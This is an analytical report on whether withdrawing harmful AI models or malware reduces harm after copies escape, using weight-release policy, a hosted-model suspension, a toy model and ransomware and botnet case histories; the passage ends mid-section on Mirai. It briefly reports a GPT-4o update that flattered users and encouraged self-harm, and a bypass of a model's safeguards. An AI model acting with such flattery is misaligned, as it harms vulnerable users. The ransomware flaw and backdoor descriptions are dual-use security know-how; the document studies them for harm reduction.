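# Does withdrawing a harmful AI tool reduce harm after its code escapes?

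## What can a withdrawal change once copies exist?

Software developers sometimes withdraw a tool because people use it to hurt others. They may delete the download page, shut down the service, or remove a model from the site that hosted it. In generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures, sound or code on request), this goes back at least to 2019, when the makers of DeepNude, an app that faked nude photographs of women, withdrew it within days of its becoming known. By the time a developer acts, somebody has usually kept a copy. Security researchers are familiar with this from malicious software, whose code leaks and can keep circulating even after its author regrets writing it and the people who ran it are arrested.

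Withdrawing a tool may still reduce harm after copies exist, even if it deletes none of them. For a surviving copy to harm anyone, someone must hear of the tool, find it, get it to run and want to use it. Withdrawal may reduce the number of people who do all of this. It may also fail to, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

### Terms

Malware is harmful software that damages or disrupts a computer, or lets an intruder into it. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Malware is written in source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer makes the finished program. Someone who has the source code, and not just the finished program, can read the malware, repair it and turn it into something new as well as run it. Some malware authors also make a builder, a program that produces ready-to-use malware from a few settings, with no programming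 needed. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls. A sample is one malware file, a variant is a modified version of a sample, and a family is a group of versions that share code and that researchers track under one name.

When an AI tool escapes, the part that gets out is usually the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model on a strong enough computer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and people specialise such models with adapters, small add-on files that make a model good at one thing, such as imitating one person's face. Adapters cost little to train and store, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) attributes their wide circulation to that. It also cites a count of 221,304 files on one model-sharing site, of which 33,804,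 about 15%, were flagged as aimed at real individuals. An adapter works only with its base model, which is larger and mostly harmless. Removing the adapter leaves the base model in place, and anyone could specialise it again.

A mirror is a copy of a file on another account or site, and a fork is a copy that someone else continues to develop. Withdrawal, or retraction, is a developer's decision to stop offering its own tool. A takedown is removal or seizure by someone else, such as the police, a court or a hosting site. Escaped code is source code, builders or weights held by people the developer cannot control, whether they got it through release, leak or theft.

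### Switching off a service, recalling a file

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Customers used the models through a server and never received the weights. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. Because a government ordered the shutdown, it was closer to a takedown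 than a withdrawal, but it would have worked the same way had Anthropic acted alone. Anthropic said its model reached hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown cut them all off in one evening, and a later decision restored access.

A host can also limit a service without shutting it down. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier succeeded over 99% of the time against the bypass that prompted the order. Every user got the change at once, whether they wanted it or not.

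A developer cannot withdraw a model file that someone else has already downloaded. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop further access by working with the sites that distribute the weights, but cannot revoke existing copies, which people can pass to one another directly. Where a legal power of recall exists, it applies only to the company and the hosting sites.

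Even firms that publish model weights accept that release is one-directional. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, says that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never close an open one. Restricting who may download a model also helps little once many people have the file, as Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with Meta's restricted release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023. Theft would have the same result. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

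Even a complete switch-off removes only one tool. Anthropic tried other models on the task in the report that had prompted the government's order. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which covers a single narrow technique. It also claims that Mythos 5 is better overall than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. So after 12 June, a misuser could have done the routine task just as well with another model, but one who wanted the full abilities of Mythos 5 would, on Anthropic's account, have found no equal substitute.

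### Copies and harm

Nobody can recall released weights, which is a strong reason to be careful before a release but a much weaker guide to what to do afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that no reliable method can stop people from using and sharing the copies they have, but that ending service for a model can make it much less accessible.

The effect of a withdrawal depends partly on what people can do with a copy. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who depend on ready-made software; skilled developers, who can modify a model on one strong machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, whose means approach those of the model's original developer. Removing the official download page may stop an ordinary user but will hardly delay a professional team. That team can then alter the model and publish the result, which lets ordinary users run a version they could not have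 made themselves. A small number of capable holders is therefore little reassurance, since one of them with a place to publish can supply everyone else.

A high number of copies is also weak evidence of how much a model is used. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of the 714,018 models they examined on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, accounted for 80% of all downloads. A withdrawn model that survives in fifty places may be one of the great majority that are hardly used, or one of the few in high demand.

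The effect of a withdrawal is the difference between the harm that followed and the harm that would have followed had the developer kept offering the tool. Nobody observes the second quantity, called the counterfactual. A rise in harm after a withdrawal might have been larger without it, and a fall might have happened anyway as interest in the tool faded.

Kapoor and colleagues apply a version of this idea to the release of open AI models. They define an open model's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. To estimate it, they ask an analyst to name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because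 attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because a model specialised on one person lets an unskilled user make images that used to take skill with Photoshop. They made the judgement on vulnerabilities in February 2024, about the models of that time. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos 5 as better at this work than all but the most skilled human experts, so the risk needs to be judged again for each new model.

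By the same reasoning, a withdrawal can undo at most what the tool added to people's ability to cause harm. If the tool added little, withdrawing it would achieve little even if every copy vanished. Withdrawing a tool that added a lot could achieve more, though surviving copies will preserve some of the harm. The fake-image case is therefore more promising for a withdrawal in principle, but Kapoor and colleagues think that containing the general-purpose models in that case is no longer feasible, since many run on a phone or a laptop. They consider action against the specially tailored models both feasible and warranted.

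Bengio and colleagues warn that when releases are judged by marginal risk, small increases that are each acceptable can add up to a large one. The same problem applies equally to withdrawals, because how easily users can find a substitute depends partly on what other developers decide. A developer who sees five similar tools and concludes that removing its own would change nothing may be right, and so may each of the other five. All six tools then stay up, though removing them together would have made a difference.

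### How a withdrawal acts, and what works against it

A withdrawal most directly affects people who do not have the tool yet. Closing the official source adds friction, meaning the extra time, skill, money or risk needed to get it. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. They do not estimate how many casual users this deters.

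For people who already have the tool, a withdrawal mainly means the end of updates and support. This can be serious for malware, since security firms learn to recognise a program and software makers fix the flaws it uses. Model weights do not wear out in that way, and the same file will make the same pictures in five years. They do fall behind newer models, however. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, expect old models to become less attractive to attackers as better ones appear, and hope the better ones will be closed and better guarded. Old models would lose their appeal with or without a withdrawal. The hope is also weaker than it was, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open ones by less than a year. Ending support also has a drawback. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open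 model works only if users choose to install it, and after a withdrawal there may be no fix to install.

A withdrawal also signals that the developer considers the tool dangerous. This will not deter people who wanted a dangerous tool. Eiras and colleagues observe that ill-intentioned users ignore licence changes and that some well-meaning users never hear of them. The warning is more likely to influence sites deciding whether to host copies, cloud companies, and programmers who have built the tool into a product. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites and downstream suppliers as the main remaining levers once a developer has lost control, and a public retraction gives these firms a reason to act.

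However, friction does not affect people who already have copies, and mirrors can keep a tool available to others. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found in *Monet* that, of 23,947 image models advertised for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, 40.76% had mirrors on other sites and 11.99% remained available after being banned from the original site. Forks can replace the updates that the developer has stopped supplying. Publicity from the announcement may lead people to look for a tool they had never heard of. Some of the people whom friction stops will use something else instead. Researchers call this displacement, and its extent often determines whether a withdrawal achieves anything.

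Timing affects all of these. Bhandari and colleagues found that interest in an open model typically surges after release and then declines, quickly for some models and slowly for others. A developer who withdraws a model after this surge has few potential new users left to deter.

### A simple model

A simple calculation shows how these forces combine. Let N0 be the number of people who have the tool on the day of the withdrawal, and n the number who would newly get it each month if it stayed available. Each month, a share d of users stop using it. Friction stops a share φ (phi) of the newcomers, and a share s of those stopped take up an equally harmful substitute. The unit is the user-month, which is one person using the tool or its substitute for one month.

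If users leave at a steady rate d, the chance that a newcomer is still a user u months after arriving is e^(−du), and the average time spent with the tool over those u months is (1 − e^(−du))/d. Adding this up for everyone who arrives during a period of T months gives the newcomers' total:

n · (T/d − (1 − e^(−dT))/d²)

Friction removes a share φ of that total and substitution puts back a share s of what friction removed, so:

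User-months avoided = φ(1 − s) · n · (T/d − (1 − e^(−dT))/d²)

People who already had the tool add another N0 · (1 − e^(−dT))/d user-months. The withdrawal does not change this amount, so N0 appears in the total but not in the reduction.

In an invented example, 1,000 people hold and use copies of a tool, 200 more would start each month, and a tenth of users give up each month. Withdrawing the tool adds friction that stops half the newcomers, but 60% of those stopped find a substitute. Without the withdrawal, total use over twelve months would be 17,012 user-months. The withdrawal avoids 2,005 of them, or 12%. The table varies one assumption at a time, and its figures are also invented.

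| Invented case, over 12 months | User-months with no withdrawal | Avoided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17,012 | 2,005 | 12% |
| Nobody finds a substitute (s = 0) | 17,012 | 5,012 | 29% |
| Demand has already dropped (n = 20) | 7,990 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Developer acts early (N0 = 200) | 11,421 | 2,005 | 18% |
| Hosted service, all users cut off | 17,012 | 6,805 | 40% |

In the starting case, surviving copies weaken the withdrawal more than substitution does. If the developer could cut off every user, as a host can, the share avoided would rise from 12% to 40%, but no further, because 60% of those users would move elsewhere. If nobody found a substitute but the copies stayed in circulation, it would rise only to 29%. Late action gives the poorest result in the table. Once newcomers have fallen to 20 a month, a withdrawal with the same friction achieves next to nothing, because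 nearly all the remaining use is by people who already have the tool.

The starting case also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. After the withdrawal, 100 people a month still get the tool and about 100 give it up, so the number of holders stays at 1,000 all year and the withdrawal appears to have done nothing. Without it, there would have been about 1,700 holders by the twelfth month. About 420 people would by then be using a substitute, so the withdrawal leaves about 280 fewer users rather than 700, a reduction that counting the tool's holders would not reveal.

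Publicity can undo the gain from a withdrawal. In the starting case, of every 100 people who look for the tool, 50 still get it and 30 use a substitute, so 80 end up using a harmful tool. If the announcement permanently raises the number of people looking by a quarter, the withdrawal no longer reduces the number of users.

The formula leaves out the effect of ending support, which would raise d. If the withdrawal added no friction, but the lack of updates made 15% of users give up each month instead of 10%, and none of them switched to another tool, ending support alone would avoid about 2,870 user-months, or 17%, more than the friction achieved in the starting case. On this comparison, withdrawal is more effective for tools that need constant maintenance than for weights, which need very little.

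The model also treats φ as constant, although friction probably fades as mirrors become better known, and it treats all users as alike. One professional criminal can do more harm in a month than a hundred curious teenagers, so if friction mostly stops the teenagers, the share of harm avoided will be smaller than the share of user-months avoided. The reverse may be true for fake intimate images of classmates, because casual users are the main danger there.

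### What the evidence can estimate

Of these quantities, n is the easiest to approximate, at least while a tool is publicly available. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, uses download counts from Hugging Face as its main sign of adoption, including monthly figures that the site supplied for the leading organisations. Bhandari and colleagues had only a running total for each model, so they began recording the totals daily in September 2024. Downloads only approximate the number of people, since one person may download a file many times and another may get it from a friend. After a withdrawal, the official counter stops while copies remain available on mirrors, so an analyst has to project what n would have been. One approach could draw on the curve that Bhandari and colleagues fitted to the number of modified versions of each model, which has one parameter for how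 soon interest peaks and another for how slowly it decays. The curve fitted most models well but failed on a minority with sudden surges, which a publicised withdrawal might cause.

N0 has the same weakness, but worse. Cumulative downloads give a rough upper limit on the number of people who took the file from the official source, but they do not show who kept it or include copies passed from person to person. There is almost no direct evidence for d. A falling rate of new downloads or new modified versions shows that fewer people are arriving, but does not show whether existing users are giving up. Casper and colleagues list the spread, use and impact of open models among the things researchers find hard to track.

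Measuring φ requires knowing how many people looked for the tool and failed to get it, and such people leave few traces. Counts of surviving files are a poor substitute. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined links to sexual image models shared by members of one online community, nearly all of which led to a single archive of removed models. Of the models there, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once and could still be downloaded. The paper recommends that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before publication. The figure is good evidence that a determined searcher can often find a removed model. It is not the failure rate of deletion, because the researchers collected only working links, which excluded any model that had vanished for good. It also doesn't measure how many people gave up when the original page went dead.

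Displacement is slightly easier to observe, since people who move sometimes turn up somewhere else. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of a community that makes fake sexual images of people without their consent, reports a brief spike in the tools and guides shared there in July and August 2025, about two months after a large host had removed models of real people. The paper treats displacement as a possible cause. Even if the spike shows that some users moved, estimating s would also require the number who stopped. The paper's monthly count of requests on the forum begins on 9 June, after the removal, so there is no earlier level for comparison.

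The last step, estimating harm from user-months, is the least certain. Bengio and colleagues find that, for most risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are. Victims of fake images may never learn that the images exist, and those who do can seldom tell which model made them. An analyst may therefore have a fair idea of how many people stopped downloading a tool, but not of how many people this spared from harm.

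## What happened when the author of Hidden Tear took his ransomware back?

In 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published two working ransomware programs as teaching material, and criminals adapted both. In January 2016 he removed one with an apology and the other because he was being blackmailed. His case is the closest parallel in malware to a well-meaning developer withdrawing a tool.

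Sen published Hidden Tear on GitHub on 16 August 2015. This version encrypted only the files in one test folder on the desktop and did nothing if that folder did not exist, but anyone with basic programming skills could change that. Sen then added EDA2, a fuller kit with a control panel, which runs on the criminal's server and collects the victims' keys.

Sen wanted to give students ransomware source code to study, because they had none. He also hoped to trap "script kiddies", people who attack others with tools they could not write themselves. *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017), an article from a data-recovery company, sets out his reasoning. Script kiddies could already buy ransomware online, so if a free version drew them away from the paid ones, their victims would face a program that Sen knew how to break. If he was right, withdrawing Hidden Tear could do harm, because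 some of its users would go back to ransomware that nobody could break.

### The flaw and the backdoor

Ransomware gives a criminal power over a victim only while nobody else can work out the key. Hidden Tear generated its password with a simple random-number function that always gives the same output from the same starting value, and it used the time since the computer had last started up as that value. Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project Forbidden Fruit Is the Sweetest* explains that the time stamp on an encrypted file and the computer's running time are enough to work out the password. But Bournemouth University's *Hidden Tear Decryptor*, a guide to one free recovery tool, warns that the tool fails if the victim has shut down or restarted the computer since the attack, which many people do when a computer misbehaves.

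For some victims, the flaw in Hidden Tear's encryption was the only way to recover their files. In January 2016 the security company Trend Micro found Cryptear.B, a Hidden Tear spin-off that posed as an Adobe Flash installer on a hacked Paraguayan website and demanded 2,000 Brazilian reals, about $500. The program saved its key in a text file, then encrypted that file along with everything else. It never sent the key to its operator, so paying would probably have achieved nothing. According to SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware*, Sen examined a sample, recognised an offline edition of his own code and found that he could recover the key from a file's time stamp.

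EDA2 encrypted files properly, so Sen put his safeguard in the control panel. It was a backdoor that let him enter a criminal's server and copy the keys. The backdoor worked only while that server was running, whereas Hidden Tear's flaw worked on the victim's computer no matter what happened to the criminal.

### The Magic blackmail

The makers of Magic, a strain that appeared in January 2016, used EDA2 and ran its control panel from a free web-hosting account. The hosting company found out and closed the account. Such takedowns normally help victims, but this one deleted the database containing the keys needed to help them. In SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware*, Sen says his main mistake was leaving the database in the criminals' hands, with no way for anyone else to get a copy. He admitted in Business Insider's *A security researcher created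 a dangerous virus for fun* that he had published EDA2 in a hurry and without extensive testing. He apologised and removed it.

Days later someone using the name jeanclaudevandan joined a thread for Magic victims on Bleeping Computer, a computer-help site, and claimed to have made Magic. This person had a backup of some of the keys and gave one away after reading that a victim had lost photographs of his newborn son. Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* (2016) reports that the blackmailer offered the rest if Sen removed Hidden Tear too and paid three bitcoins, then about $1,200. Bleeping Computer's founder, Lawrence Abrams, who had already urged Sen to withdraw his projects, persuaded the blackmailer to drop the demand for money.

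Sen still refused. Russia and Turkey were in a political crisis, he had found messages supporting Vladimir Putin in Magic's code, and he expected any concession to bring further demands. He gave in after the blackmailers threatened, in private emails, to attack his employer. "Unfortunately, I couldn't risk my career and accepted their demand," he told Business Insider. He agreed to take Hidden Tear down within three days, and the blackmailers agreed to give out keys for free for fifteen days. Ecosyste.ms' *hidden-tear*, an index record of the project, dates the last change to 27 January 2016, 164 days after publication. Only a notice remains, in which Sen says that he has abandoned the project and invites researchers who want the code to write from a university or company address. utkusen's *eda2*, the GitHub page for Sen's second program, has the same notice.

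Magic's victims got their files back, which is the clearest benefit of the withdrawal. They did so because the blackmailer gave Sen the keys in exchange for withdrawing the code, not because the code became scarcer. Few developers who retract a tool will have that kind of leverage. Sen also stopped making ransomware, after releasing Hidden Tear, its offline edition and EDA2 in about five months. Stopping may have prevented further spin-offs, but nobody can tell how many.

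The blackmailer claimed to be protecting people from free tools that criminals could misuse. Sen suspected that the blackmailer was a ransomware developer who wanted to get rid of a free competitor. If he was right, at least one criminal expected to gain business from the withdrawal.

### What the counts show

Commentators soon decided that the withdrawal had failed, but criminals must have written most of the samples cited as evidence while the code was still public. Bonderud (2016), writing for IBM's security site on 8 February, said that the withdrawal "hasn't stopped the spread of new iterations". He was referring to the 24 samples that Jornt van der Wiel of the security company Kaspersky had just described in Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*. SecurityWeek's *Variants Spawn From Hidden Tear Ransomware*, which reported the same samples, places the withdrawal only a week earlier.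 The spin-offs that Bonderud names, Magic, Linux.Encoder and Cryptear.B, are also older than the withdrawal.

The samples therefore show what five months of free access produced, and much of it was poorly made. Four variants encrypted files without saving the key anywhere. Others tried to send it to example.com, a placeholder address that no criminal controls. Van der Wiel saw few victims, and because the copycats had not fixed Sen's flaw, those victims could in principle recover their files. He worried more about copycats who started from well-made malware, as some later did with Babuk and LockBit.

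Evidence from after the withdrawal begins in March 2016. Softpedia's *Far Cry Primal crack distributes EDA2-based ransomware* (2016) describes a criminal, apparently in Poland, who used EDA2 to build ransomware and hid it in a supposed crack for a video game. Researchers alerted Sen, who used his backdoor in EDA2 to enter the criminal's server and published 656 keys. By then, three victims had paid about $200 each. The withdrawal had not kept the code from the criminal, though he may have obtained it before January. His copy still contained the backdoor weeks after the press had reported it, and this limited his takings to roughly $600.

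Antazo, Gelera and colleagues at Trend Micro report in *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear, EDA2* that three more strains appeared within one to two weeks in August. One posed as a Korean messaging app and another as the game Pokémon Go. The third, FSociety, still did nothing unless it found Sen's test folder.

Trend Micro also published the nearest thing to a time series, in its spring 2017 *Ransomware Recap*. The company reported first detecting Hidden Tear variants in July 2016. Their activity peaked that October and dropped quickly, then rose from that slump by 142% between January and March 2017. Trend Micro gave no absolute numbers and did not say whether "activity" meant new variants or infected computers.

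The July 2016 starting date is also strange, because Trend Micro had itself found Cryptear.B six months earlier. The explanation is probably a change in naming. Most of the spin-offs in the 2017 article have detection names that begin with HIDDENTEAR, but the company had filed Cryptear.B under CRYPTEAR and Magic under MEMEKAP. A count based on the newer label would miss these older programs, so Hidden Tear would seem to surge half a year after its author withdrew it.

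Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee said that nearly 30% of the new ransomware it discovered in June 2017 used Hidden Tear code. This share is more useful than a count, which could rise simply because ransomware in general was spreading. But it measures new strains, not victims, and novices can account for much of it with clumsy variants that hurt few people. There is also no comparable share from before the withdrawal.

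Academic work supports the same conclusion, with a similar weakness. In *Dual-use Research in Ransomware Attacks*, Genç and Lenzini (2020) analysed 21 ransomware samples that encrypted files and found code from public sources in nine, six of which had copied Hidden Tear. They collected only programs for .NET, the Microsoft platform for which Sen wrote his code, so their sample almost certainly overstates Hidden Tear's share of all ransomware.

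The figures show that the code did not die out after its author removed it. They can't show whether removal helped, because nobody knows how many spin-offs there would have been if Sen had kept the page up and continued adding to it. The timing suggests that any effect was small. Sen left his code up for more than five months, whereas DeepNude's makers acted within days. Ecosyste.ms records 452 forks of Sen's project, but not when people made them. The security researcher Yonathan Klijnsma had raised objections with Sen from the first day and had asked GitHub to remove the project, according to SecurityWeek's *Educational Ransomware Abused by Cybercriminals* (2016).

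### How long a planted flaw lasts

A flaw planted before release is in every copy, including those that a withdrawal cannot reach. In March 2016 Sen's backdoor helped hundreds of victims of a program that he no longer offered. But such a flaw lasts only until somebody repairs it. Another 2017 issue of Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes a strain that took its encryption from Hidden Tear but generated its keys differently, so Sen's method no longer worked. Klijnsma had predicted such a change because Sen had explained the weakness in public. Sen could hardly have kept it secret for long, since victims need to know that a cure exists and criminals read the same announcements.

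Mikhail Zaitsev tried to avoid the problem with CryptoTrooper, a Linux ransomware program he published in 2016. He kept the source code of its flawed encryption module to himself, so most novices could not fix the flaw. He later removed the program, but other developers had already forked it, as with Hidden Tear.

Genç and Lenzini could still recover keys from the copied samples they studied, years after Sen's explanation, because many copyists had not improved the code. But planted flaws also fail when careless copying breaks the ransomware. Some Hidden Tear variants destroyed files instead of encrypting them, and a recovered key cannot restore those files.

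### PowerShell Empire

PowerShell Empire's developers stopped supporting it on 31 July 2019 but did not try to take it back. Empire is a post-exploitation framework, a program for controlling a computer after breaking into it. Its developers presented it at a security conference in 2015 for testers whom companies hire to attack them. Real intruders used it as well, and NCSC New Zealand's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* (2018) lists it among five widely misused tools. The developers did not give misuse as their reason for stopping. G5 Cyber Security's *PowerShell Empire Framework Is No Longer Maintained* quotes them on the security improvements Microsoft had made in the previous few years.

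By then people had forked the project more than 1,500 times, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Resurrected PowerShell Empire Framework Converted to Python 3*. One fork belonged to BC Security, a company that wanted a working copy for students at a conference workshop. Offensive Security, which maintains the Kali collection of security tools, then asked BC Security to convert Empire from Python 2 to Python 3. Support for Python 2 was to end on 1 January 2020, and without the conversion Empire would have become steadily harder to run. BC Security released the new edition before that date.

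In the previous section's simple model, ending support could reduce use more than friction does. Empire went unsupported for only five months before teachers and testers with lawful uses for it took it over. Fewer people have lawful reasons to maintain ransomware, but Genç and Lenzini found improved versions of Hidden Tear in circulation too.

Recorded Future (2022), a company that tracks online threats, counted 289 Empire control servers in 2020 and 269 in 2021, a fall of 7%. Its count for the rival tool Cobalt Strike rose from 1,441 to 3,691, partly because detection improved, and its count for Sliver, another rival, rose from 27 to 169. Empire was therefore becoming less common relative to these rivals, but it was still in use, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called it "an ongoing concern". The Empire count may be too low, because BC Security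 had changed a network signature that defenders used to recognise the tool. It also does not separate criminals' servers from those of hired testers. Both years came after Empire's revival, so the count cannot show whether the tool lost users during the months it had no maintainer.

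## How many derivatives follow a malware leak, and for how long?

Hidden Tear was a teaching program, and most of the people who copied it were novices. Four escapes of professional malware are documented well enough to compare: the bank-fraud kit Zeus in 2011, the botnet program Mirai in 2016, the Babuk ransomware in 2021, and the builder for another ransomware program, LockBit 3.0, in 2022. Mirai's author published his code on purpose. Insiders leaked Babuk and the LockBit builder, and Zeus was on sale in criminal forums before it turned up for free. Nobody tried to withdraw any of the four, but they show what happens to code that nobody can recall. A developer who withdraws a tool late is in the same position.

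New malware followed every time. Estimates of how much vary enormously, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Samples, variants and families

Samples are the easiest thing to count, but the count can be misleading. Security companies recognise a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and even the smallest change to the file gives it a new hash. Mirai, for example, hijacks internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it fails. These devices contain many kinds of processor, so an operator compiles the same source code once for each kind. Many versions also contain the address of the operator's control server, so moving to a new server means compiling everything again. An operator who compiles for eight kinds of processor would need 1,250 rebuilds to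 produce ten thousand samples. That is three or four rebuilds a day for a year, and a script can do them all automatically.

Liu and Wang (2018), in *Tracking Mirai variants*, collected more than 32,000 Mirai samples up to May 2018 and studied only those for two kinds of processor, because the rest were largely duplicates. Three samples had different names, Cult, OWARI and JOSHO, but probably the same author, because they scrambled their settings with the same key, had settings of similar length and took orders from the same server. Liu and Wang also traced 54 samples with two names, two keys and four server addresses to one group, which they identified by the unusually long list of fake web-browser descriptions it had added.

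Researchers call those names branches. A branch name is a word that Mirai's operator puts into the command the program uses when it infects a device. The default is MIRAI, but many operators replace it with their own. Counting branches overstates the number of operators when one group uses several names, and understates it when several groups keep the default. Some samples have no branch name, and a few use the names of unrelated malware, including Zeus.

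Antivirus companies' family labels are even broader. An analyst can tell from a label that a file is some kind of Mirai, but not whose version it is. Labels can also be wrong when malware authors mix code from several sources, and companies sometimes change them, as Trend Micro apparently did with Hidden Tear.

The most careful alternative is lineage analysis, which compares the code itself and draws a family tree. *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) is the largest such study of malware for connected devices. The researchers took 93,652 samples submitted between January 2015 and August 2018 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. They unpacked the compressed samples and set aside standard library code where they could recognise it, since two unrelated programs may contain the same library. They then used a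 comparison tool to score each function in one sample against the functions in another, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The more functions scored above 0.5, the more closely related they judged the two samples to be. They linked each sample to its nearest relatives to produce a tree for each type of processor.

They grouped samples with the same set of function names, which gave 2,091 candidate variants across the ten largest families. They confirmed 240 of these by matching them to source code online. The count of 240 is too low because this method can't confirm variants whose source code stayed private. The count of 2,091 is probably too high because renaming one function makes a sample count as a new variant even if it behaves the same. They excluded samples stripped of function names unless they could recover the names from a matching sample.

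Another weakness of lineage analysis is that code similarity doesn't show which of two programs came first. Cozzi and colleagues needed dates for that, and for most samples the best available date was the day somebody first uploaded the file or wrote about it. Malware can circulate for months before then. So a program that shares code with a leaked one may descend from the leak, from an earlier private copy, or from code that both authors had borrowed.

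Borrowing of this kind is common even without a leak. The MalSource project, which Cozzi and colleagues summarise, examined the source code of 456 Windows malware programs spanning more than forty years. It found code shared between different families, and between malware and harmless software. The shared parts were mostly routine: tricks for hindering analysts, small utility functions and lists of common passwords. A shared utility function is therefore much weaker evidence of descent than a shared program structure with the same mistakes in the same places.

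### Zeus

Zeus infected Windows computers and stole online-banking credentials. Its author sold it as a kit for up to $10,000, according to The Register's *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011). The article reported on 10 May that anyone who knew where to look could get the source code for the latest version for free. Peter Kruse of the Danish security firm CSIS had found it in at least three places and considered it permanently available. He thought the paid market for Zeus might shrink and that new kits might appear that copied the code and added features.

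The first known derivative was for sale by August. Mieres reported in *Ice IX, the First Crimeware Based on the Leaked ZeuS Sources* that a kit called Ice IX cost $1,800, less than a fifth of Zeus's highest price. That suggests a delay of three months after the leak. But Mieres also wrote that Ice IX had been in use since the beginning of the year, which would put it four months before the leak that supposedly produced it.

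*Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (The Hacker News, 2011) offers a likely explanation. It reports that on 23 March CSIS had described the source code being sold on at least two criminal forums. The makers of Ice IX may have bought a copy before the public leak. If so, any delay measured from the date of the leak will be too short.

Citadel was another derivative, and CIO's *Leak of ZeusVM malware building tool might cause botnet surge* describes a third, ZeusVM, also known as KINS. ZeusVM then leaked too. This time the builder and control panel got out but the program's source code did not, so newcomers could run their own ZeusVM botnets but could not develop the malware much further.

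The best-known successor to Zeus, Gameover Zeus, probably should not be counted as a derivative of the leak. Earlier versions took instructions from a central server, but computers infected with Gameover passed them to one another, which made the botnet harder to shut down. CERT Polska (2013), Poland's computer emergency team, treated Gameover as one of the spin-offs that appeared after the leak. Gameover did appear a few months after the leak, but most of the other evidence suggests it was not a spin-off.

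The Finnish security company F-Secure found that every sample of the new version contained the same public key for checking the operator's signature. It concluded that a single group ran the whole botnet and had not resold the kit. It also thought an outsider could not have made such extensive changes to the leaked code in so short a time. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) lists private builds that ran from September 2010 to September 2011 and led up to Gameover, so the private line began eight months before the leak. *GameOver ZeuS* (2015), the paper that accompanied their Black Hat conference talk, reports that the group had by then operated for well over five years. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reports that Zeus's author built Gameover himself after a staged retirement.

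The 2011 leak was therefore almost certainly not responsible for the money that Gameover stole, since the same group would have had the same program without it. Gameover is easy to mistake for a derivative of the leak because its code resembles that of the true derivatives. Wyke (2014), a researcher at the security company Sophos, noted in May 2014 that Citadel, Gameover and Ice IX all came from a common codebase, which made them easier to analyse. All three were still active then, three years after the leak.

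### Mirai

Mirai's author posted its source code under the name Anna-senpai on 30 September 2016, days after his botnet had knocked KrebsOnSecurity, a well-known security journalist's website, offline. His stated reasons were that he had made his money and that too many people were now watching. He claimed that he used to control as many as 380,000 devices, but that internet providers had started cleaning up and the number was down to about 300,000 "and dropping" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016).

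Within weeks the trend seemed to reverse. Threatpost reported an estimate by the internet provider Level 3 that the number of infected devices had risen from 213,000 to 493,000 after the release. People usually quote this figure for the effect of the leak, but it may overstate the increase. Level 3 counted devices in contact with the control servers it knew about and said its view was incomplete, so some of the increase could come from finding more servers.

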